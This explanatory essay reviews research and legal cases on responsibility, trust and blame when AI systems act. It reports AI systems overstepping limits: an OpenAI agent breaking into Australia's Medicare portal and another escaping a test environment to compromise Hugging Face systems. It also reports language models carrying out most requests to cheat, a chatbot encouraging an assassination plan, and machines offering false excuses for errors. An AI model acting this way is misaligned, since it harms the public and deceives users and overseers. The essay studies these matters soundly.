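Dong and Bocian's participants all responded to imagined situations. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people a real $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Around 35 per cent of participants involved it, even though this made the experiment take much longer. Those who did gave away significantly less money than the others.

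People with generous dispositions, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that stingy people simply like using it. Tontrup and Sprigman think generous people have the most guilt to avoid when they keep the money. They also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of the AI, to check whether the AI's apparent agency mattered. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it, although they may have formed that opinion because it suited them.

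There is some evidence that people delegate moral choices to an AI more readily than to another person. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. In most versions, the researchers actually paid out one donation in ten. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another participant. In the first study, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7 per cent when it was a person. In the second, which had broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent.

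People who delegated rated how responsible they felt and wanted to be about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and another quarter of a point lower if they had delegated to an AI. Because they had chosen to delegate, some may have felt less responsible from the start.

In the first study, 44 per cent of participants who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 and 44 per cent. Hüholt and Szech suspect that faith in the AI's judgment was partly an excuse for escaping responsibility, even though few participants gave that as their reason. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5), while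 those who could delegate only to a person showed no such difference. The shift is small, so it probably explains only a little of the faith in the AI.

The choice of charity did not affect what participants earned. If they were avoiding anything, it was the discomfort of choosing which children to help, which seems more forgivable than keeping a stranger's money.

### Cheating without saying so

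In the experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants could earn money by lying. They saw ten die rolls and received one cent for every point reported, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

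| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same whether people had to delegate or chose to. Köbis and colleagues think that a dial or a set of examples lets people get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules had to spell out every false report and were still less honest than people who reported in person, a result the researchers had not expected.

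The dial may also have made people look somewhat less honest than they were. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random had about a 14 per cent chance of being classed as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead, so careless dial-turning doesn't explain them.

As with felt responsibility, the effect of using a machine depends on whether it is compared with acting alone or with using another person. Participants who wrote their instructions in ordinary language asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines to. In another experiment, participants had to report income for a tax that went to charity. They told machines to declare 83 per cent of the income and humans to declare 85 per cent.

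Human agents fully carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But a manager who delegates to a compliant machine doesn't have to consider that it might refuse, as they would with a person.

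Delegation can also make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which everyone in a group stands to lose unless its members contribute enough. Its players shared an interest in cooperating, whereas a person reporting die rolls gains only by lying. But Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, found that people chose selfishly more often when their choices made up a smaller part of the data that trained an algorithm.

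### Feeling responsible and being responsible

The participant who set the dial to maximum profit was still free to choose, and only avoided having to put his choice into words. However innocent he felt, he could have chosen accuracy, and he had good reason to expect what the machine would do. The drone overseer with one option had lost most of her choice, so she was largely right to feel less responsible. In the van case, the supervisor could have struck any item off the agent's list. If she feels less responsible because the agent drew it up, her position is more like that of the participant with the dial than that of the overseer.

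Other people may not accept delegation to a machine as an excuse either. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what most others would consider appropriate in games about dividing money. When the recipient had no say, people judged a split less appropriate if a language model made it on someone's behalf than if the person made it directly.

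Feelings of responsibility are also hard to measure. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. They said they felt less responsible when working with an AI, but in the morally difficult cases there was a rise in an indirect measure of how much they felt their actions were their own. Some participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) treated an AI's reasoning as a guide to the correct answer to a moral question, and still felt the decision was entirely theirs.

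It isn't clear that people behave worse because they feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel's players felt less responsible when they shared the decision, but they did not clearly feel less guilty or choose the selfish split more often. Köbis and colleagues found much more cheating, but no clear pattern in the moral emotions participants reported. To find out whether the agent has made its supervisor careless, the van firm would learn more from checking how often she opens the list than from asking how responsible she feels.

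## Experiments on how responsibility affects trust

A driver who learns that an AI agent schedules her van's brake inspections may wonder whether it is good at the job and who will answer for it if a van crashes. Researchers have tested whether the second question affects how much people trust a machine, but their findings depend partly on what they counted as trust.

### Measuring trust

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that researchers use "trust" to mean several different things. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgment about a system, for example that it is reliable. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system when something could go wrong. Trusting behaviour is action, such as following the system's advice. None of these shows whether the system deserves trust, since an unsafe system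 can make a good impression.

People's attitudes and behaviour often don't match. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because it makes them anxious or the stakes are high, while others use a system they say they don't trust. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. Measuring only attitudes or only behaviour would have missed this mismatch.

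An overall average for trust in AI also leaves out differences between uses and countries. In a survey of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted it more in healthcare than in managing staff. In a review of earlier studies, average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, though people in different countries may also use rating scales differently.

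Responsibility probably affects moral trust, the belief that a system is ethical and sincere, more than performance trust, the belief that it is competent. People can have moral trust in a machine whether or not that makes philosophical sense. How much each kind matters depends on the machine. Among 20 AI systems studied, performance predicted people's overall trust in Google Maps better than morality did, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones.

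Many trust questionnaires mix questions about whether a system is reliable with questions about whether it has integrity. One popular scale combines the answers to both into one score. If a machine's score goes up after it takes the blame for an error, people may think it is more competent, or they may only think it was decent to admit the error.

### An AI expert in a rescue

In *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues measured trust, responsibility and behaviour in the same 428 people, who played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and could reach only one place in time. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that this might kill people on the ground. For each decision, operators had 30 seconds to choose one of three locations. They might have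 an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people at one and a 51 per cent chance of saving 87 at another.

An expert either recommended a location or chose one that the operator could veto. Participants made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and both gave advice of the same quality. Participants then rated the experts on scales that went up to 7.

| | AI expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
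| Performance trust | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Moral trust | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Overall trust | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Moral responsibility for the harm | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Advice rejected, first two decisions | 52% and 55% | 50% and 49% |
| Advice rejected, last two decisions | 39% and 38% | 46% and 43% |

Ratings of the experts differed far more for responsibility than for any kind of trust. Participants put some of the responsibility on the AI's programmer (3.7) and seller (3.8), and they felt equally responsible themselves whichever expert they worked with.

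The AI's moral trust score of 4.5 probably overstates how morally trustworthy people found it. Participants could mark a quality as not applicable, and on average about 121 did so for each moral quality of the AI, compared with 45 for the human. The score excludes these answers, so it largely leaves out people who thought it made no sense to call a machine sincere.

According to the paper's abstract, people accepted the AI's advice more often than the human's, but this was true only of the last two decisions, and the difference was small. Still, participants held the AI much less responsible than the human and followed its advice at least as often, which is evidence against the simple view that people rely most on whoever they can hold responsible.

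However, the task suited a computer. An 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people saves about 28 on average, while a 51 per cent chance of saving 87 saves about 44, and not everyone can work that out in 30 seconds. Performance trust may therefore have mattered more than moral trust. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared average ratings of the two experts but did not test whether the participants who held the AI more responsible trusted it more.

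In *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer and Loi (2025) compared trust in an AI with trust in a human expert of equal ability, in experiments with 1,276 people across five areas in which AI is used. About half of the participants trusted the AI and the human equally, though this varied considerably between areas. On average, participants still held the human more morally responsible than the AI. They also blamed the AI's supervisor more than the human expert's supervisor.

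Equal trust therefore seems compatible with unequal responsibility, unless the people who trusted both equally also held both equally responsible. Kneer and Loi conclude that ordinary people see no responsibility gap when AI causes harm, but that Danaher's retribution gap is a real possibility. The extra blame for the supervisor fits Danaher's worry about scapegoats.

### Machines that apologise

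Humans and AIs differ in many ways besides responsibility, so comparing them can't isolate its effect on trust. A better method is to vary only how much responsibility a machine claims. The clearest experiments do this by varying what the machine says after a mistake.

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) had 37 people shop online with five voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood one order, for example by adding a hair bow to the basket when the customer wanted an archery bow, and then found the right item. One assistant didn't apologise. The other four apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or shifted it. The serious assistant that took the blame said it had confused the items and sometimes had trouble with words that sound the same. The serious one that shifted the blame said the engineering team "must have made an error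 in the system update last night".

On five-point scales, participants rated the serious assistant that took the blame as more intelligent (4.2 against 3.6) and more likeable (4.3 against 3.6) than the serious one that shifted it. They also liked it more than the assistant that never apologised (3.8). They were less willing to use the serious assistant that shifted the blame again than the one that never apologised (3.2 against 3.8).

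Mahmood and colleagues didn't measure trust directly. Their closest measure was willingness to use the assistant again, which was not clearly higher when the assistant took the blame than when it stayed silent. Their intelligence scale also included a rating from "irresponsible" to "responsible", so an assistant could have scored higher on it just by accepting responsibility. The sample was small, and most participants were young women.

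A 2026 paper on AI advisers found nearly the opposite. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of that paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two studies in which people received estimates from an AI or a human expert. One task was objective (estimating a weight) and the other subjective (scoring attractiveness). After some accurate estimates, the adviser made a large error, then said nothing, simply apologised, or apologised and named a cause. When the AI named a cause, it either admitted a limitation of its own, such as not yet supporting certain features of the image, or blamed the information fed into it, which had not included similar images.

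The researchers measured reliance by the weight people gave to the advice. For example, someone who guesses 60 kg, hears the adviser say 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway towards it. When advisers made an error and apologised, the weight of their advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. A simple apology from the AI repaired neither reliance nor confidence in its advice.

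In the weight task, naming a cause helped restore reliance on the AI, and blaming outside information helped more than admitting a limitation. Naming a cause made no clear difference in the attractiveness task. It also had no clear effect on how confident people said they were in the advice, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed the effect on reliance.

### Why the results conflict

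The difference between objective and subjective tasks doesn't explain the conflict. A shopping order is objective too, since the customer either wanted an archery bow or didn't. If blaming outside causes worked best in all objective tasks, it should have worked for the shopping assistant.

The choice of measure may explain part of the difference in results. People might like a machine that takes responsibility for a mistake but rely on one that still seems accurate. But willingness to use an assistant again is closer to reliance than to liking, and assistants that shifted the blame did badly on that measure.

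The type of machine is a better explanation. Kim and Song, in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, had 193 people play an investment game with advice from an AI. Some of the AI agents had a picture of a person and called themselves "I", while others had a picture of a computer and called themselves an algorithm. According to Mahmood and colleagues' account of the study, the human-like agent did better when it accepted full responsibility, while the machine-like one lost less trust when it partly blamed an outside cause.

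This may be because people think a machine's abilities are fixed, so when a machine admits a limitation, they expect the error to happen again. They may expect something more human-like to learn from its mistakes. That would fit the two conflicting studies, since the shopping assistant spoke in a woman's voice and referred to itself as "I", while the weight estimator called itself a tool.

What the machine blames may also matter. Researchers disagree on what counts as taking responsibility. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* uses an AI that blames a failure on inaccurate data as an example of accepting responsibility, but the weight study counted an AI that blamed the information fed into it as avoiding responsibility.

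The shopping assistant blamed its engineers and said they updated it often. To a customer, the engineers and the assistant belong to the same company, so this explanation hardly sounds like an outside cause. It also gives her a reason to expect more errors. Missing images sound more like a problem that will affect only unusual pictures. People may therefore care more about whether the error will happen again than about who takes the blame.

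*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A robot that admits to bad faith accepts a lot of responsibility, but it also gives people a reason to expect more bad faith. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in other robot experiments, taking the blame worked better than denying it, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. A denial is unlikely to reassure someone who has just watched the fault happen that there won't be another.

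Kim and Song varied how human-like the machine seemed within a single task, so human-likeness is the explanation with the best evidence. Researchers could test whether the expected recurrence of the error matters separately by having one machine blame either itself or an outside cause, and describe the fault as either permanent or already fixed. If people mainly care about recurrence, a fixed fault should reduce trust less than a permanent one, regardless of what the machine blames.

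Explanations seem to help at least as much as expressions of regret. Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche tested ways to repair trust with 261 people whose chatbot had failed. According to TU Dortmund, apologies and explanations restored stated trust about equally, but explanations did more to keep people using the chatbot. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but favoured empathic ones when the chatbot had shown bias. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own mistake kept its reputation for expertise better than one corrected by an outside source.

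Apologies also work less well after repeated mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* describes a study of 240 people in which trust was hard to win back after a robot had made several errors, whether it apologised, denied fault, explained itself or promised to do better. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks such a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

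### When the more effective apology is false

In the shopping and weight experiments, the researchers planned both the errors and the excuses. A company with a real product can often find out what went wrong, but it has a commercial reason to offer whichever explanation keeps people using the product.

Suppose the weight estimator makes a mistake because it can't handle certain features of an image, but its apology attributes the mistake to missing information. People will start following its estimates again, and it will make the same mistake on the next image with those features. Everett and colleagues argue that people should trust a system only as far as it is trustworthy. By that standard, the more effective apology would do harm by restoring more reliance than the tool warrants.

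According to OwnYourAI, the 2026 paper suggests that a false excuse may be acceptable if it is meant kindly, for example to keep people calm when they rely on a navigation aid in a high-stakes situation. That seems a poor example, because people in danger need to know whether the next direction will be wrong too, and a comforting excuse could lead them to follow another wrong direction.

Taking the blame can be just as misleading. If an engineer's careless update had caused the shopping error, the assistant with the most likeable apology would have been covering for the engineer. Likewise, if the van agent apologized for misjudging the brake inspection, the drivers might think better of it and never ask who told it to cut costs.

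*Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbot apologies are never genuine, because chatbots only echo what people say and are not the kind of agent that can apologise. If so, an apology from a machine is no evidence that anyone has accepted responsibility. A company could instead have its machine report what went wrong, whether it might happen again and which person will deal with it. People might well accept this. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with help from an AI assistant, and they trusted it more when it told them about its mistakes than when it did not try to repair their trust.

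### The people who answer for a machine

People may trust a human expert less after the expert makes a mistake, even if an AI working with the expert catches it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a university timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that one of the courses was invalid. The adviser then corrected the mistake alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

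When advisers had made a mistake, participants still trusted them less and were less willing to use them again. The AI gained no extra trust for catching the error. Kim and colleagues infer that people still held the adviser responsible, but the study measured only trust and willingness to return. Participants may instead have concluded that the adviser was less competent.

They also found no clear difference between the ways of involving the AI. Each of the six versions of the experiment had only about 26 participants, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The adviser lost the least trust when the AI checked automatically, though this may have been due to chance.

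People may hold the company behind a machine more responsible for a failure than the machine itself. In *Users taking the blame?*, participants rated the firm's responsibility at 4.6 when a service robot succeeded and 5.7 when it failed. They rated the robot's responsibility at 4.6 after a success and 5.0 after a failure, a difference that could be due to chance. In a study by Tolmeijer and colleagues, participants also held the AI's programmer and seller more responsible than the AI.

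If people expect a company to answer for its machine, the company's conduct may affect their trust more than how the machine apologises. But the company's assurances may not persuade them much. In August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reported that people trusted the makers of AI even less than they trusted AI itself.

Accepting a decision as legitimate is different from trusting the machine that helped make it. Someone who loses a court case might think the court's software is accurate but still want a judge to answer for the ruling. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explaining how an AI reaches decisions made people trust AI-assisted rulings more and feel less inclined to appeal when they lost.

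That suggests an explanation can make a ruling more acceptable. But a general account of how the software works doesn't tell a defendant why she lost, and she can't question it as she could question a judge. Appeals are one of the main ways courts answer for their mistakes, so if the explanation discourages people from appealing against a wrong ruling, the court could end up more trusted and less accountable. To find out how much it matters who answers for a ruling, researchers would have to vary only that and give everyone the same explanation.

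### Which way the influence runs

Responsibility might affect trust, trust might affect blame, or something else might affect both. The apology experiments give some support to the idea that responsibility affects trust. Researchers varied how much responsibility the machine claimed, and this changed how far people trusted or relied on it. The effect could be positive or negative, since claiming responsibility helped trust in Kim and Song's human-like agent but hurt trust in their machine-like one.

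These experiments also varied only what the machine claimed, and people can hear a machine accept blame without believing it is morally responsible. Mahmood and colleagues checked whether participants had noticed which assistants acknowledged the mistake as their own, but not whether they held those assistants morally responsible. Apologies also give information about the fault and may sound polite or evasive, so any of these, rather than responsibility, may have changed people's minds.

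None of these experiments changed how much people trusted a machine and then measured how much they blamed it. People who trusted a machine more might blame it more when it failed, because they felt let down, or less, because they were quicker to forgive it. Everett and colleagues worry that calling AI "trustworthy" could encourage people to hold the machine responsible instead of its developers, but their evidence is mostly about how labels and familiar words shape people's ideas in general.

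Researchers could test whether trust in a machine affects how much people blame it by giving some participants a machine with an excellent record and others one with a mediocre record, then having both machines make the same mistake. But the record might affect blame directly rather than through trust, because a single error after a hundred successes looks more like bad luck.

Perceived mind may affect both trust and blame, but the evidence is mixed. Kim and Song found that making an agent seem more human changed how its apology affected trust. In Joo's experiment, however, Tay's biography increased blame without reducing trust. These results don't settle the question, because the picture and the word "I" in Kim and Song's study may work differently from the biography's story about hiking and a dog.

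A visible mistake is a simpler common cause of lower trust and greater perceived responsibility. Kim and colleagues found that errors lowered trust in the adviser, and *Users taking the blame?* found that a robot's failure made the firm seem more responsible. If mistakes have both effects, the people or machines that seem most responsible for harm will often be the least trusted, even if responsibility itself has no effect on trust.

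Self-interest could have a similar effect. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to think an AI immoral or unjust when its unfair decision benefits them. A manager whose bonus depends on the van agent's savings might therefore trust the agent more than the drivers do, and be slower to blame it after a crash.

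## Accidents, court rulings and laws: who has had to answer

Unlike participants in an experiment, who can blame a machine as much as they like, courts can only punish or charge a party that the law recognises. In the cases below, that has meant a person or an organisation. The cases show who has had to answer for what machines did, and how they tried to avoid it.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

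The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

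Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation, the only criminal sentence in the case.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a whole system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they had little practice with.

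Elish's idea mainly concerns people who had limited control, but Vasquez could brake and had a duty to watch the road. Her guilt doesn't seem to have been invented to protect Uber. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires intervention, and the board criticised Uber for doing too little about this. The stronger complaint about Tempe is that nobody else was punished. Shank and DeSanti's participants faulted a human monitor less than a human who decided alone, but a prosecutor looking for one negligent individual will naturally start with the monitor.

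Uber never had to defend itself at a trial, so no court considered whether the car's autonomy excused the company.

### Dividing a crash into percentages

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

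Tesla argued that McGee was in charge, not that Autopilot had acted on its own. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, blaming the driver was Tesla's usual strategy in such cases, and it had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders and had made no driving mistake. The judge let the case go to trial because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively.

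In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla (Marquette Law School, 2025). McGee was not a party to the trial because he had already settled (*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*).

The jury awarded $329 million, of which $129 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla owes only its 33 per cent share of the compensation, or about $42.6 million, but all of the punitive damages, for a total of roughly $243 million. Punitive damages are about as close as a civil court comes to blaming a company, and the jurors imposed them for Tesla's conduct, not Autopilot's.

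The percentages depend on the format as well as on the jurors' views of who caused what. Like the participants in two of Joo's studies, the jurors had to divide a fixed total. They could not give Autopilot a separate share, so a juror who thought the software had failed could express this only by giving more to Tesla and less to McGee. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, by contrast, McGee and the design of the car could each have had a degree of responsibility of 1 if both were necessary for the crash.

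Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and its allies asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because they think it would force carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

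### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada came closest to saying that the machine should be held responsible for what it did. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved passengers afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and in February 2024 he won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

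The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the quoted words to the airline, but they are the tribunal's. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, but the tribunal answered that he had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another.

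The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to give customers accurate information, without needing to consider how the chatbot worked or whether anyone could have predicted its mistake. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, though, and a chatbot that gives the wrong refund policy is a weak test of machine autonomy.

### Google's own words

The Munich ruling against Google, which the press reported in June 2026, deals more closely with what a machine does. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing business into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, then described the business as known for dubious practices. The Overview had confused two publishers with other companies.

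The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, according to the publishers, a similar overview had appeared again.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). The publishers had not asked for damages, but Google has to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. If Google breaks the order, the court can fine it up to €250,000 each time or detain members of its management.

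Google argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. The court disagreed for three main reasons:

1. The overview put its answer in its own words and its own order, and made claims that none of the linked pages made.
2. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
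3. People can find their way around the internet without AI summaries, so the special protection that German courts give to search engines doesn't carry over.

The rule the court applied does not require fault, so nobody had to show that a Google employee had been careless. The court also worried that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have no one to sue, since they couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never said these things. Matthias thought that unpredictable machines could leave nobody responsible, and the Munich court used the danger of such an outcome as a reason to hold somebody liable.

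The judgment shows that liability depends little on what goes on inside the machine. Google could have claimed some protection for free expression. But the court held that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" rather than a person's conviction, according to the English version in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). So the statement belonged to Google although nobody there had believed it or even thought about it. That would be an odd kind of moral responsibility, but for liability it is enough that Google offered and controlled the system.

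Google also told the court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a party isn't excused for making a statement just because users can disprove it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. This seems right, because a company that advertises a summary as a way to save time can hardly blame people for not spending that time checking it.

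The ruling's reach is less certain. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and considered the errors "specific and narrow". The court noted that a company might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained twice and Google had not checked. A higher court could therefore uphold the result on that narrower ground.

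Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging. He cites a Frankfurt court that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamburg court that applied it to something a chatbot made up, and a court in Hamm whose decision can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand an AI summary as a digest of other people's pages, for which the search company only supplies the technical means.

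The two decisions concern different areas of law, so both could stand. Grünecker, a law firm, finds the Berlin view more realistic. That is plausible when an overview repeats a false claim from a page it links to, because the victim can take action against the page's publisher, but much less so when the AI made the claim up, as in the Munich case.

### An agent in a government portal

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It had obtained non-public data, though SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the breach happened in June.

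Albanese ordered a forensic investigation and, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026), expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by how late OpenAI had disclosed the breach. It also reports that the breach may have affected three other government systems. The government then faced questions too, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

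The chief executive had to answer to a prime minister, and officials had to answer for what they did with the news. This is answerability and some institutional accountability, but not punishment. The dispute has mostly been political, so OpenAI has not had to argue in court that the agent acted autonomously. That argument would not excuse the late disclosure, because disclosure was a decision for people.

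Criminal law is poorly suited to such a case. If a person had broken into the portal, prosecutors would ask what the intruder knew and intended. The agent has no intent that the law recognises, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. OpenAI had already reported in July that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, considers how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply to such incidents.

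*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it, perhaps by hiring people online who don't know what they are part of. The story of Henry Brown and the bank hack is similar. Participants blamed both the AI and Henry, but a criminal court might be unable to convict either, because the AI isn't a legal person and Henry didn't intend a hack.

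Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and told him he could do it. Police arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook says Buckingham Palace). Under English law, very little encouragement can make someone an accessory. The Court of Appeal once suggested that replying "oh goody" to a man who says he will kill his wife would be enough. A human friend who said what the chatbot said would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge sentenced Chail to nine years, to start in a secure psychiatric hospital, and made no finding about the guilt of the chatbot or its maker.

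Krook would make users and the people AI agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would add offences for developers. Extending strict liability to the people agents hire seems unwise, because a courier who delivers a parcel for an agent may know less about the plan than anyone else involved and would easily become a moral crumple zone. Krook also considers punishing the AI itself, but finds the idea unsatisfying and impractical.

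### The autonomy defence

California has barred defendants from using Air Canada's argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives a philosophical reason for such a rule. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a person prompting each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for an agent that can govern itself by principles it has thought about and accepted. A company that explains an accident by its system's autonomy has shown only that the system is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the explanation makes it sound as if somebody else made the decision. Schneier gives an economic reason. If companies had to answer for their staff but not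 for their software, they could escape liability by replacing staff with software.

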